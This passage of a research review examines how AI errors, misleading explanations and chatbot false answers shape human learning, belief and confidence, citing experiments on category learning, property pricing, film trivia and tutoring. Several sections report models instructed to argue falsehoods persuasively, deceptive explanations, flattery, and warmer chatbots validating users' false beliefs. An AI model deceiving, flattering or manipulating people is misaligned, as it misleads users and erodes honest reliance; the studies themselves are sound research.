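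Her reasoning would be sensible if the feed were a fair sample. If the program in the alien experiment had drawn at random from eight equally common categories, the chance of missing a particular one in 128 trials would have been (7/8)¹²⁸, or about 1 in 26 million. Someone who believes that the examples are random should therefore take a category's absence as strong evidence that it is very rare. The mistake is the belief that the examples are random, and people can't correct it by looking at the examples alone.

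Earlier work by the same group supports this explanation. In *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning*, Bahg, Galdo and colleagues (2021) simulated learners on a computer and found that personalised selection distorted the categories they learned, even when they were well-intentioned. In *The effects of personalization on category learning*, Bahg, Day and colleagues (2022) fitted an attention model to people's responses. The results suggested that people become overconfident if they assume that features they haven't looked at resemble those they have.

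The size of the effect is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people for each set of categories. Bahg and colleagues report Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more probable the results are if personalisation distorts learning than if it makes no difference. In the two sets that showed an effect, the Bayes factors ranged from about 4 to 30 for the pattern of errors, and from 1.4, which is almost no evidence, to 10 for plain accuracy. A third set showed no sign of harm, but even the control group kept confusing neighbouring categories, so the task may have been too hard to reveal any. A second test, in which people rated whether two aliens belonged to the same category, also found no clear harm.

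The active learners' results make it more likely that the program caused the distortion. These learners were free to skip boxes, yet they studied all eight categories about equally, and their errors showed no sign of distortion. The control group is a weaker comparison because it had to open every box, and the extra information could explain its better scores.

### How long does it last?

In the 2026 experiments by Vicente and Matute, the online sessions took 13 or 14 minutes on average, and the unaided phase began as soon as the AI was switched off. Experiments with the tissue task have therefore shown that the AI's influence lasts for a few minutes after people stop using it. The 2023 paper calls the influence long-term, but a test in the same sitting can't establish that. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the biases they measured last.

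It's hard to guess what a longer study would find. The errors might fade overnight, but people who use an AI at work may see its mistakes for months, and in both laboratories the errors increased with exposure. Vicente and Matute mention a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This suggests professionals can learn from a model they work with, but it doesn't show how long they would retain an error.

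Data from forecasting, however, provide weak evidence against carry-over. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of questions. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT came out to −0.28 afterwards, whereas it should have risen if forecasters had been absorbing the models' errors. The evidence is weak because the mix of questions may have changed over the same period. The high correlation before ChatGPT is consistent with the first half of Glickman and Sharot's loop, in which a model picks up its errors from people.

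The laboratory tasks also differ from real learning in ways that probably make carry-over more likely. The participants had no prior experience to check the AI's output against. In the tissue task they knew the right rule, but they had learned it only minutes earlier from a dozen practice samples. Once the main task began, nobody told them which of their answers were wrong. If they had been told, they would have seen that the AI was wrong about the critical samples ten times out of ten, and most would presumably have stopped trusting it on those.

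Feedback would help much less for the people who learned about aliens from a personalised feed. The feed labelled every alien correctly, so checking the answers would only have confirmed what they thought they knew. They needed to see the aliens the program had left out.

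## What do people learn when the AI's answer is right but its stated reason is wrong?

Telling people the correct answer doesn't help much if the AI was right for a bad reason. Suppose the dermatology trainee's program correctly labels a lesion as melanoma, but its heat map highlights the ruler. A biopsy would confirm the label, and she might think it also confirmed that the ruler was evidence of melanoma. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of a bad reason pair it with a correct answer, because if the answer were also wrong, as in some medical studies, the wrong answer alone could cause the harm.

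### Correct labels, wrong reasons

The building experiment by Spitzer and colleagues comes closest to the trainee's situation. The 160 participants first read short descriptions of the three styles. Art Nouveau has curving, asymmetrical lines inspired by nature, Art Deco has angular lines that point upwards, and Georgian fronts are strictly symmetrical. The labels and explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. To get incorrect explanations, the researchers asked it to classify each photograph and then give a misleading reason in two or three sentences, using features visible in the picture. A building correctly labelled "Art Nouveau" might therefore come with an explanation that cited its angular lines.

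Spitzer and colleagues distinguish three ways an explanation can fail. Its features may not fit the label, its claims about architecture may be false, or it may mention things that aren't in the picture. Their incorrect explanations failed in only the first two ways. Anyone who remembered the descriptions, or clicked a button to see them again, could notice that angular lines didn't fit "Art Nouveau". The glow on the ruler would be harder to catch, because the ruler is in the photograph and the trainee hasn't read that rulers belong with harmless moles.

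On the post-test, people who had read incorrect explanations scored 9 points below those who had read correct ones, but the gap was not significant at the conventional .05 level (p = .085). An earlier version of the paper called the gap significant and counted it as confirming the hypothesis that incorrect explanations impair procedural knowledge. The journal version gives the same p-value and concludes that the data do not support the hypothesis, but its abstract still states it as a finding.

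Even the p-value of .085 is too low. Spitzer and colleagues made three comparisons on the post-test, and the Holm-Bonferroni correction they used multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, which would turn the uncorrected .043 into about .13. With six photographs per person, the 9-point gap is about half a photograph each. The estimates of improvement since the pre-test are just as imprecise. Incorrect explanations could plausibly have made people improve by 17 points less than correct ones did, or by 12 points more, so the experiment doesn't rule out serious harm either.

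There are two reasons to expect a small effect in this design. First, correct explanations didn't teach people more than labels alone (both groups improved by about 14 points), so most of the learning probably came from seeing twelve correctly labelled buildings. Second, GPT-4o wrote a new justification for every photograph, so people had no single false rule to learn. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample task, the AI made the same mistake each time, and people could pick it up as a rule. Spitzer and colleagues also tested only total accuracy. A more sensitive analysis would have checked whether people mixed up the same styles as the explanations did.

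### What people could say about the styles

After the post-test, participants described each style in their own words. ChatGPT graded the answers from 0 to 5 against the descriptions from the start of the study, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders. The table shows these grades as percentages, along with accuracy while the AI was available and how demanding people found the task.

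| Help in the middle phase | Correct in that phase | Written answers | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 57.2% | 35.4% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 62.4% | 28.8% |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 60.0% | 28.3% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 54.6% | 33.6% |

People who had read incorrect explanations wrote the worst answers, scoring 8 points below people who had seen only labels, a significant difference after correction (p = .046). This is the paper's best evidence that a bad reason damages what people know, but it is fragile. The test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only harm, and a two-sided test would double the p-value to about .09. Their scores were not significantly lower than those of people who had correct explanations (p = .104) or no AI (p = .241).

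The grades also partly measured memory for the opening descriptions. One participant who scored 4.33 wrote that Art Deco has "angular, upward-pointing lines", almost word for word from the description every participant received. Another wrote that Georgian buildings often have bricks and don't look modern. That is a usable way to tell them from the other two styles, but this person's answers scored only 1.66.

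Incorrect explanations may have confused people's memory of which features went with which style. This would fit Spitzer and colleagues' name for their result, the "misinformation effect". They borrowed the term from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who found that misleading information can distort people's memory of an event. They also suggest that participants made the right decisions for the wrong reasons, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. To confirm this, researchers would need to find individuals who sorted the buildings well but explained them badly, because group averages don't show whether these were the same people.

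### When a bad reason discredits a good answer

Every label the AI gave in the building experiment was correct, so people who had its help could make a mistake only by rejecting a label. Those who saw incorrect explanations did so 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those who saw correct ones (p = .021). Some of them presumably noticed that the explanation didn't match the label and trusted the explanation. The group that saw incorrect explanations found the task nearly as demanding as people without help did, yet rated the AI about as trustworthy as the group that saw correct ones did.

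Other experiments have found similar effects on decisions. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024), 136 people identified bird species with help from an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. The wrong explanations led people who knew nothing about birds to rely on the AI when they shouldn't have, or not to rely on it when they should have. In *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic puzzles with correct advice but misleading explanations, and the explanations influenced them too. Neither experiment tested what people could do on their own afterwards.

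### Where an explanation sends people's attention

An explanation can change what a person believes only if it changes what they notice. A heat map marks a place in the image but doesn't show which feature matters there. If the map highlights the border of a mole, the trainee has to guess whether the program responded to the mole's shape, its colour or the skin next to it. A list of features names the property, so the trainee has less to guess but also learns the stated reason more directly.

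The instructions in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) show how much a feature list can teach. Participants sort photographs of two kinds of sparrow with an AI that looks for six features and classifies the bird from the ones it finds. The instructions define each feature, illustrate the body part it refers to and name the species it predicts. A striped chest points to a Savannah sparrow, and plain sides to a Le Conte sparrow. Boxes below each photograph display the features. A beginner would quickly learn to check the chest and throat, but nothing would prompt them to check the beak, which isn't on the list.

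Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed people about explanations for a bird-identification app, and some participants thought the explanations could help them learn to identify birds. Participants tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their own photograph, and some found heat maps too coarse. One participant objected that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet", but a beginner might not have known enough about birds to object and might have started studying feet.

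*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured how explanations affect people's own judgments. In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. They could keep ten units of money or lend them to a stranger, who would either pay back double or keep everything. They saw ten facts about each borrower, including scores for competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made ten decisions without the AI, then twenty with its prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then judged the first ten borrowers again without it. During the game, they did not find out which borrowers had repaid.

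Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw coloured bars showing how far each trait had pushed it up or down. The bars came from LIME, a common method that makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. By comparing people's decisions across borrowers, Bauer and colleagues could estimate how much weight people gave each trait.

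While the bars were on the screen, people gave more weight to competitiveness and patience, which had the strongest effects on the AI's predictions. They gave 45% less weight to agreeableness, the trait they had relied on most at first, because the bars showed that it hardly mattered. They also gave 27% less weight to the prediction itself.

After the AI was gone, only some of these changes lasted. People still gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight, and patience about 1.6 times. Agreeableness went back to where it had started. People who had seen predictions without bars showed no significant lasting change in how they weighed the traits. (Bauer and colleagues drew no conclusions about four of the ten traits, because the two groups may have treated them differently from the beginning.)

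The lasting changes made people's decisions worse. Both groups were right about 60% of the time at the start. In the last stage, people who had seen the bars were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions. Much of the harm came from decisions about very competitive borrowers, whom people already distrusted. When the AI, which took all ten traits into account, predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, people who saw the bars still refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for people who didn't see them.

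Nobody had altered these explanations. Competitiveness did count against a borrower in the model, but it was one of ten factors, and people treated it as decisive. An accurate explanation of a model can therefore leave people with a worse rule than they had before.

### A local pattern in a new city

The second study by Bauer and colleagues tested whether experts would take a pattern from an explanation and apply it where it doesn't hold. The 153 participants, all from the German property industry, estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and whether the district had a low, average or high share of Green Party voters.

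The experts first used sliders to estimate how much each attribute raised or lowered the price. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation in euros. These explanations used a method called SHAP, which divides the prediction among the attributes. A high share of Green voters, for instance, added about €652. Finally, everyone set the sliders again without help.

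Bauer and colleagues model the new belief as a mixture of the old belief and the explanation:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Here, a is the weight a person gives their old belief, from 1 if they ignore the explanation to 0 if they adopt it completely. Seeing explanations appears to have shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the old belief to the explanation. An expert who thought a high Green vote added €100 and saw an explanation that put it at €652 would end up at 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 652, or €238. On average, experts who saw explanations moved their sliders by €299, compared with about €166 in each of the other groups.

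Experts then priced one more flat without help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. According to Bauer and colleagues, the link between Green voters and prices doesn't exist there. The table shows the average estimates per square metre.

| Help with the earlier flats | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 | +€479 |
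| Prediction only | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Prediction and explanation | €3,140 | €6,092 | +€2,952 |

This is strong evidence that people can turn a pattern in an explanation into a belief that they apply elsewhere. The experts relied on the Green vote much as the trainee relied on rulers at the new clinic. A high Green vote probably accompanies other things that make a Frankfurt district expensive, but the experts came to treat the vote itself as adding value.

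Each average comes from a few dozen people at most, though, and the effect for districts with many Green voters was significant only at the 10% level. The experts had learned to use a misleading cue, but their estimates for Chemnitz were not significantly further from the real prices than those of the other groups.

Experts gave an explanation more weight when it agreed with a belief they held confidently (about 0.45) than when it contradicted one (0.15). For beliefs they were less sure of, agreement made no significant difference.

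Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They argue that under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, an explanation should count equally whether or not it agrees with what a person already thinks. That is right if the person knows how reliable the AI is. If they don't, a surprising explanation is also some evidence that the AI is faulty, so discounting it makes sense. But discounting surprising explanations, even when sensible, leaves people exposed to explanations that exaggerate what they already believe, as the bars did with competitive borrowers.

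### From a correlation to a cause

Some data-analysis programs answer "why" questions by searching for correlations, so they can find a real pattern but give the wrong reason for it. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (Law, Lo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Explain Data, a feature of the commercial program Tableau. When asked why students in Massachusetts have high average scores on the maths part of the ACT, a college admission test, it suggested the state's low rate of teenage pregnancy. US states with lower teenage pregnancy rates do tend to have higher scores, but that doesn't mean one causes the other.

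Law and colleagues produced similar claims from a table of 258 facts about each state. Of the 33,153 possible pairs of facts, 1,522 had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. Some pairs could be read as sensible causal claims, such as that low employment leads to poverty. Others could be read as stranger ones, such as that a lack of internet access at home leads to older people having all their teeth extracted. In a preliminary survey, 18 of 20 people called the claim about teeth unreasonable.

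In the first experiment, 200 people read a mix of reasonable, unreasonable and doubtful claims. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw a scatterplot of the two variables, with or without a sentence describing the correlation, and a fourth group saw all of this plus a warning that the system might confuse correlation with causation. People disagreed less with the unreasonable claims when they saw a scatterplot. Part of this shift is defensible, since a correlation is some evidence for a cause, though weak, and people who saw only the claim had no proof that the correlation existed. But participants also tended to associate correlation with causation.

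The warning seemed to reduce that tendency, but it also made people more cautious about reasonable claims. In a second experiment, another 200 people saw only reasonable claims, and neither the scatterplot nor the warning had these effects. A chart may therefore matter most when a claim sounds wrong and people are looking for a reason to accept or reject it.

People's prior beliefs probably matter too. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* compares people's judgements of causal links between pairs of variables with and without charts. That comparison is important for learners, who often have no prior view to set against the chart. Almost anyone can see that a broadband connection won't prevent tooth loss, but a student new to economics or medicine may have no such instinct about the variables in a textbook dataset.

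## What does a chatbot's false answer do to belief and confidence?

People often ask chatbots for facts, so the errors they meet there tend to be single false claims, such as "melanoma never occurs on the sole of the foot." A reader can believe the claim, reject it or remain unsure, and being unsure at least gives her a reason to keep looking.

### Fewer blanks, more errors

Access to a chatbot makes people much less willing to admit that they don't know something, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). They ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People could leave any question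 blank or write that they didn't know.

The researchers chose these details because online text rarely mentions them, so a language model is likely to make them up. Their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. For example, its answer was that Monica drives a Fiat 500, when she drives a Toyota Aygo.

Study 2 split 812 people into four groups. Two groups could click to see the AI's answer to each question, and two had no AI. One group in each pair gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. After each question, people rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the shares of correct and declined answers.

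| Group | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 55% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI available | 10% | 89% | 1% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 46% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 17% | 81% | 2% | 73.5 |

When no money was at stake, the share of wrong answers was 34 percentage points higher among people who had the AI than among those who didn't. Their share of blank answers was 16 points lower and their share of correct answers was 18 points lower, so they gave nearly two-thirds fewer correct answers than they would have on their own.

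People without the AI had a good sense of how little they knew. If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, they were about 30% sure and 28% right, while people with the AI were 76% sure and 10% right. Some of the difference in confidence could arise because people with the AI rarely declined to answer, and people presumably report little confidence when they decline. But even if every declined question counted as zero confidence, people without the AI would have averaged only about 36% on the questions they answered, still far below 76%.

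With money at stake, people were somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's answer on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. That was still well below the 28% for people with no AI and no money at stake. On these figures, the average person would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and 8 cents without it, while someone who declined all six would have lost nothing.

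The other experiments gave similar results. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. People with the AI then declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2% without stakes, but people without the AI declined 41%. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results. Without money at stake, people declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right.

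Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But participants had little reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably have trusted this one. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the rest. So the experiments measure how a false answer affects people who receive one, not how often chatbots leave people worse off.

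The effect is still unusually large. In earlier research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Part of the difference may be due to when people saw the AI's answer. The people who judged sad and happy faces, for instance, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and usually kept it when the AI disagreed. People answering the film questions could read the AI's answer before forming their own.

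Work by Shaw and Nave (2026) supports the same conclusion. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". They didn't measure whether people declined to answer.

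### Can people tell a bad adviser from a good one?

A chatbot that keeps making mistakes would do less damage if people noticed and stopped believing it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9.)

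Participants then discussed five of their questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. Some people saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), and others never did. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question.

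| Experiment | Person's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record had no detectable effect on whether people followed its advice. The rates were 38% for the AI that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, a difference well within the range of chance (p = .351). With feedback, people were much more likely to follow the AI that had been right.

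The figures for Experiment 3 all show responses to bad advice, because the AI argued for a false answer on the fifth question in every group. Before it did, people were on average 95% sure of the correct answer. Feedback protected people from the AI with a bad record, but it seems to have made the AI with a good record more dangerous. Among people who had seen proof that this AI was right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had seen no proof. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

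It is hard to match trust to an adviser's record without feedback, because a good adviser and a bad one can look identical. Suppose a participant feels very sure of four answers, two right and two wrong. An AI that always argues for the truth will agree with her right answers and dispute her wrong ones, while an AI that always argues for the falsehood will do the reverse. Either way, the AI agrees with her twice and disagrees with her twice, and she is equally sure each time, so she can't tell which kind of adviser she has without the correct answers.

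Jones and colleagues arranged the first four questions in this way, which makes their experiments a hard test. The questions were also tricky enough that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If someone is right about nine in ten of the things she feels sure of in a subject, an adviser that is always wrong would contradict her on those nine, and she would soon notice. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have few firm beliefs to check the answers against.

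People picked up some clues from the AI's arguments about whether it was right. On the earlier questions in Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with people who got no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But they didn't carry this suspicion over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Experiment 2, people without feedback said afterwards that the always-wrong AI had made more mistakes than the always-right one, though they had followed both equally.

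Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In Experiment 1, people saw the AI get four answers in a row wrong and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still switched to its answer 61% of the time. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure of their own answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of such a switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence from 0 to 1. Confidence averaged 21%, so people would have switched about 40% of the time anyway, and the discredited AI's influence accounts for the other 20 or so percentage points. In Experiment 3, where people were sure of their answers, 21% followed the discredited AI, which was not significantly more than expected by chance.

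The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. On the fifth question in Experiment 1, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The increase in confidence is about as big as the difference Marcoccia and colleagues found with film questions, although the AI in Experiment 1 was right about half the time.

These experiments are only partly comparable to everyday chatbot use. The researchers instructed the model to persuade people, using false information if necessary. Most participants were students, who got no reward for accuracy. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a particular falsehood, and it is right most of the time. The closest match is probably the AI that was right four times and then wrong.

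### A false answer after a run of true ones

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in a search task. They asked 917 people questions about three topics, including the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, and gave them short news videos that contained the answers. One group had only the videos. The others could also question an AI that had processed the same videos. For some of them, the AI gave correct answers in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third without warning.

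The false answers lowered accuracy most among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. These people got only about 20% of the questions right. Compared with people who hadn't watched it either but had no AI, their accuracy was 29 percentage points lower for short videos and 32 points lower for longer ones. Among people who had watched it, the false answers lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. But people chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

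Relying on the AI had been sensible up to then. Its correct answers saved time and raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. These people still scored lower than AI users who had watched it, by about 5 points for short videos and 8 for longer ones. Correct answers helped about as much as false ones hurt, so someone who wasn't going to watch would do better using the AI as long as it was right more than about half the time. But people couldn't tell which of their answers were false. Their average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, a truthful one or a deceptive one.

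Unlike in the film experiments, the AI didn't raise people's confidence. People with only the videos were already confident, probably because they knew the answers were in front of them, whereas people facing obscure film questions knew they were guessing. In both cases, people who received false answers ended up fairly sure of them.

A few people became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the AI and then checked the video on 7.9% of questions when the AI was truthful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With longer videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. No video was longer than four minutes, so checking was quick, but most real questions to a chatbot have no source that is so easy to consult.

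### Why false answers convince

A chatbot's false answer can change people's minds partly because the chatbot can argue for it. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, about half of the 420 participants had no conversation and saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched to that answer, compared with 42% of the participants who had a conversation.

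In MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true, then saw an AI's accurate or deceptive verdict. For some, the AI also explained its verdict. Deceptive verdicts shifted people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than honest ones.

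Deceptive explanations may have worked so well because an AI that is free to invent its reasons can choose whatever sounds convincing. Another possibility is that people already believed most of the true headlines and doubted most of the fake ones, so honest explanations mostly confirmed their views and had less room to change them.

Explanations worked less well when they had nothing to do with the headline. People can notice that a reason doesn't support a claim, even if they can't check whether the reason is true. Jones and colleagues found something similar with the sourdough question. When they told their model to argue that the starter would be half its final size on day 5, it conceded in 54% of the conversations. Anyone who keeps doubling from day 5 can see that the answer is wrong. The claim about melanoma on the sole contains no such contradiction, so readers who don't already know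 it is false can't find the error by reasoning.

Prior knowledge protects people from false answers mainly when they are confident in it. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI disagreed with the person and its record couldn't have affected the outcome. Among people who were 90% sure of their answer, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Among people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability had no extra protection. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

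Language models also argue better than most people do. In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. But the human advisers often knew little about the question. One argued that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The experiment didn't test how GPT-5 would compare with a physics teacher.

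Feedback also affected trust in GPT-5 more than trust in people. After GPT-5 had given four correct answers, 90% of participants switched to its answer on the last question, compared with 55% after it had given two correct and two incorrect ones. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because 83% of participants switched to the AI's answer before it had any track record, Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high, and that errors lower it more than correct answers raise it.

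Flattery may be part of why people believe AI systems. Across the experiments, AI advisers that flattered people early in a conversation were more likely to persuade them, even after the researchers accounted for how people had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. Flattery also can't be the main reason, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive though it flattered people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

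### The effect of a friendly manner

A model's style can make a claim more credible without adding any argument for it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was and had it give false information to 477 people. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each submitted one question from a list, and one of the false replies was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

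People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. According to Liao and Sundar, this is because a conversational style makes people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and don't detect emotions. People then trust the chatbot more, even though its style is not evidence that ginger treats cancer.

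The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the reply, and some of them had to click it. A fourth group had no such option. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the icon, and nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice.

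People who click voluntarily may already be suspicious, so comparing them with people who don't click could exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory version avoids this problem because everyone had to click. But it would be less useful in practice if people learned to click through it without reading, as they do with many pop-ups. A test with a single question to an unfamiliar chatbot can't show whether they would.

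Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. The ratings don't show whether users missed the errors or noticed them and liked the writing anyway. Missing them would be much worse for someone learning a subject.

Training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes*. If Liao and Sundar are right about style, making a chatbot warmer could give people more false answers and make them more inclined to believe each one.

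### After the conversation ends

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes of the false answer, so they don't show whether people would still believe it the next day or use it in their work.

In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real or fake, discussed their judgments with an AI, and then judged new pairs alone. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new pairs without it had fallen by 15.3%.

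That decline is evidence that people can do worse alone after weeks of using a helpful AI, not that they kept a particular false belief. Waning effort over the month could account for some of it.

People forget most trivia they read, and they will probably forget a chatbot's wrong answer about a turtle in a cartoon. But they can also remember a claim after forgetting where they got it. The dermatology trainee might doubt what a chatbot told her about melanoma on the sole, and a month later recall the claim as something she learned in her training.

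A false answer might also alter a correct memory, as in Loftus's misinformation effect, and the film questions are well suited to testing this. Some participants had presumably seen *Bend It Like Beckham* and could have pictured the uniform. When the AI gave them a different colour, they may have deferred to it while still remembering the right one, or they may have begun to picture the wrong one. Their answer that day would be the same either way. If the researchers asked again a week later, without the AI, people who had only deferred could go back to the colour they remembered, while people whose memory had changed would still give the AI's colour.

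## Do learners taught with AI help come away with errors or with skill?

Wrong answers matter more when people use AI to learn than when they ask it about a film. People use chatbots to study statistics, algebra and physics, and some medical trainees learn from programs that read scans. The results from these settings conflict. In one experiment, learners whose chatbot made mistakes scored about 35 percentage points lower on their practice problems. In another, learners improved even though every piece of feedback contained errors. Medical novices who had worked with an imperfect AI later read scans better on their own than novices who had never had one.

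### Errors that learners missed

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the largest harm. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button under it, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

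According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. The errors they missed also lowered their belief that they could master the material (self-efficacy).

Some learners checked a reply only if it clashed with something they already knew, which gives a beginner little protection. A beginner whose own idea is wrong may check the true replies and accept the false ones. Other learners assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted it less caught more of its errors.

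Neither Stevens News nor the paper's abstract mentions a later test without the chatbot. Learners could use the chatbot while they practised, so the 35-point gap measures harm during use, and the lasting harm could be much smaller. The setting was also quasi-experimental, so the researchers couldn't rely on random assignment alone to make the groups comparable.

People with less experience of chatbots and people who weren't native English speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. Women, and people who knew less statistics, had bigger drops in their practice scores when they met errors. These are separate findings, because a learner can notice an error without reporting it, or miss one that makes little difference to her answers. Stevens News doesn't give figures for the subgroups or explain why women's scores fell more. With 177 people in total, each subgroup estimate rests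 on a small number of learners.

### Errors that did little harm

Wrong feedback did not stop people from learning mathematics in a randomised experiment by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They gave 252 learners twelve problems on a tutoring platform. Three groups got feedback from a language model, and a fourth got none. The feedback was all correct for the first group, half of it contained errors for the second, and all of it did for the third. Learners answered the same two questions for each lesson before and after.

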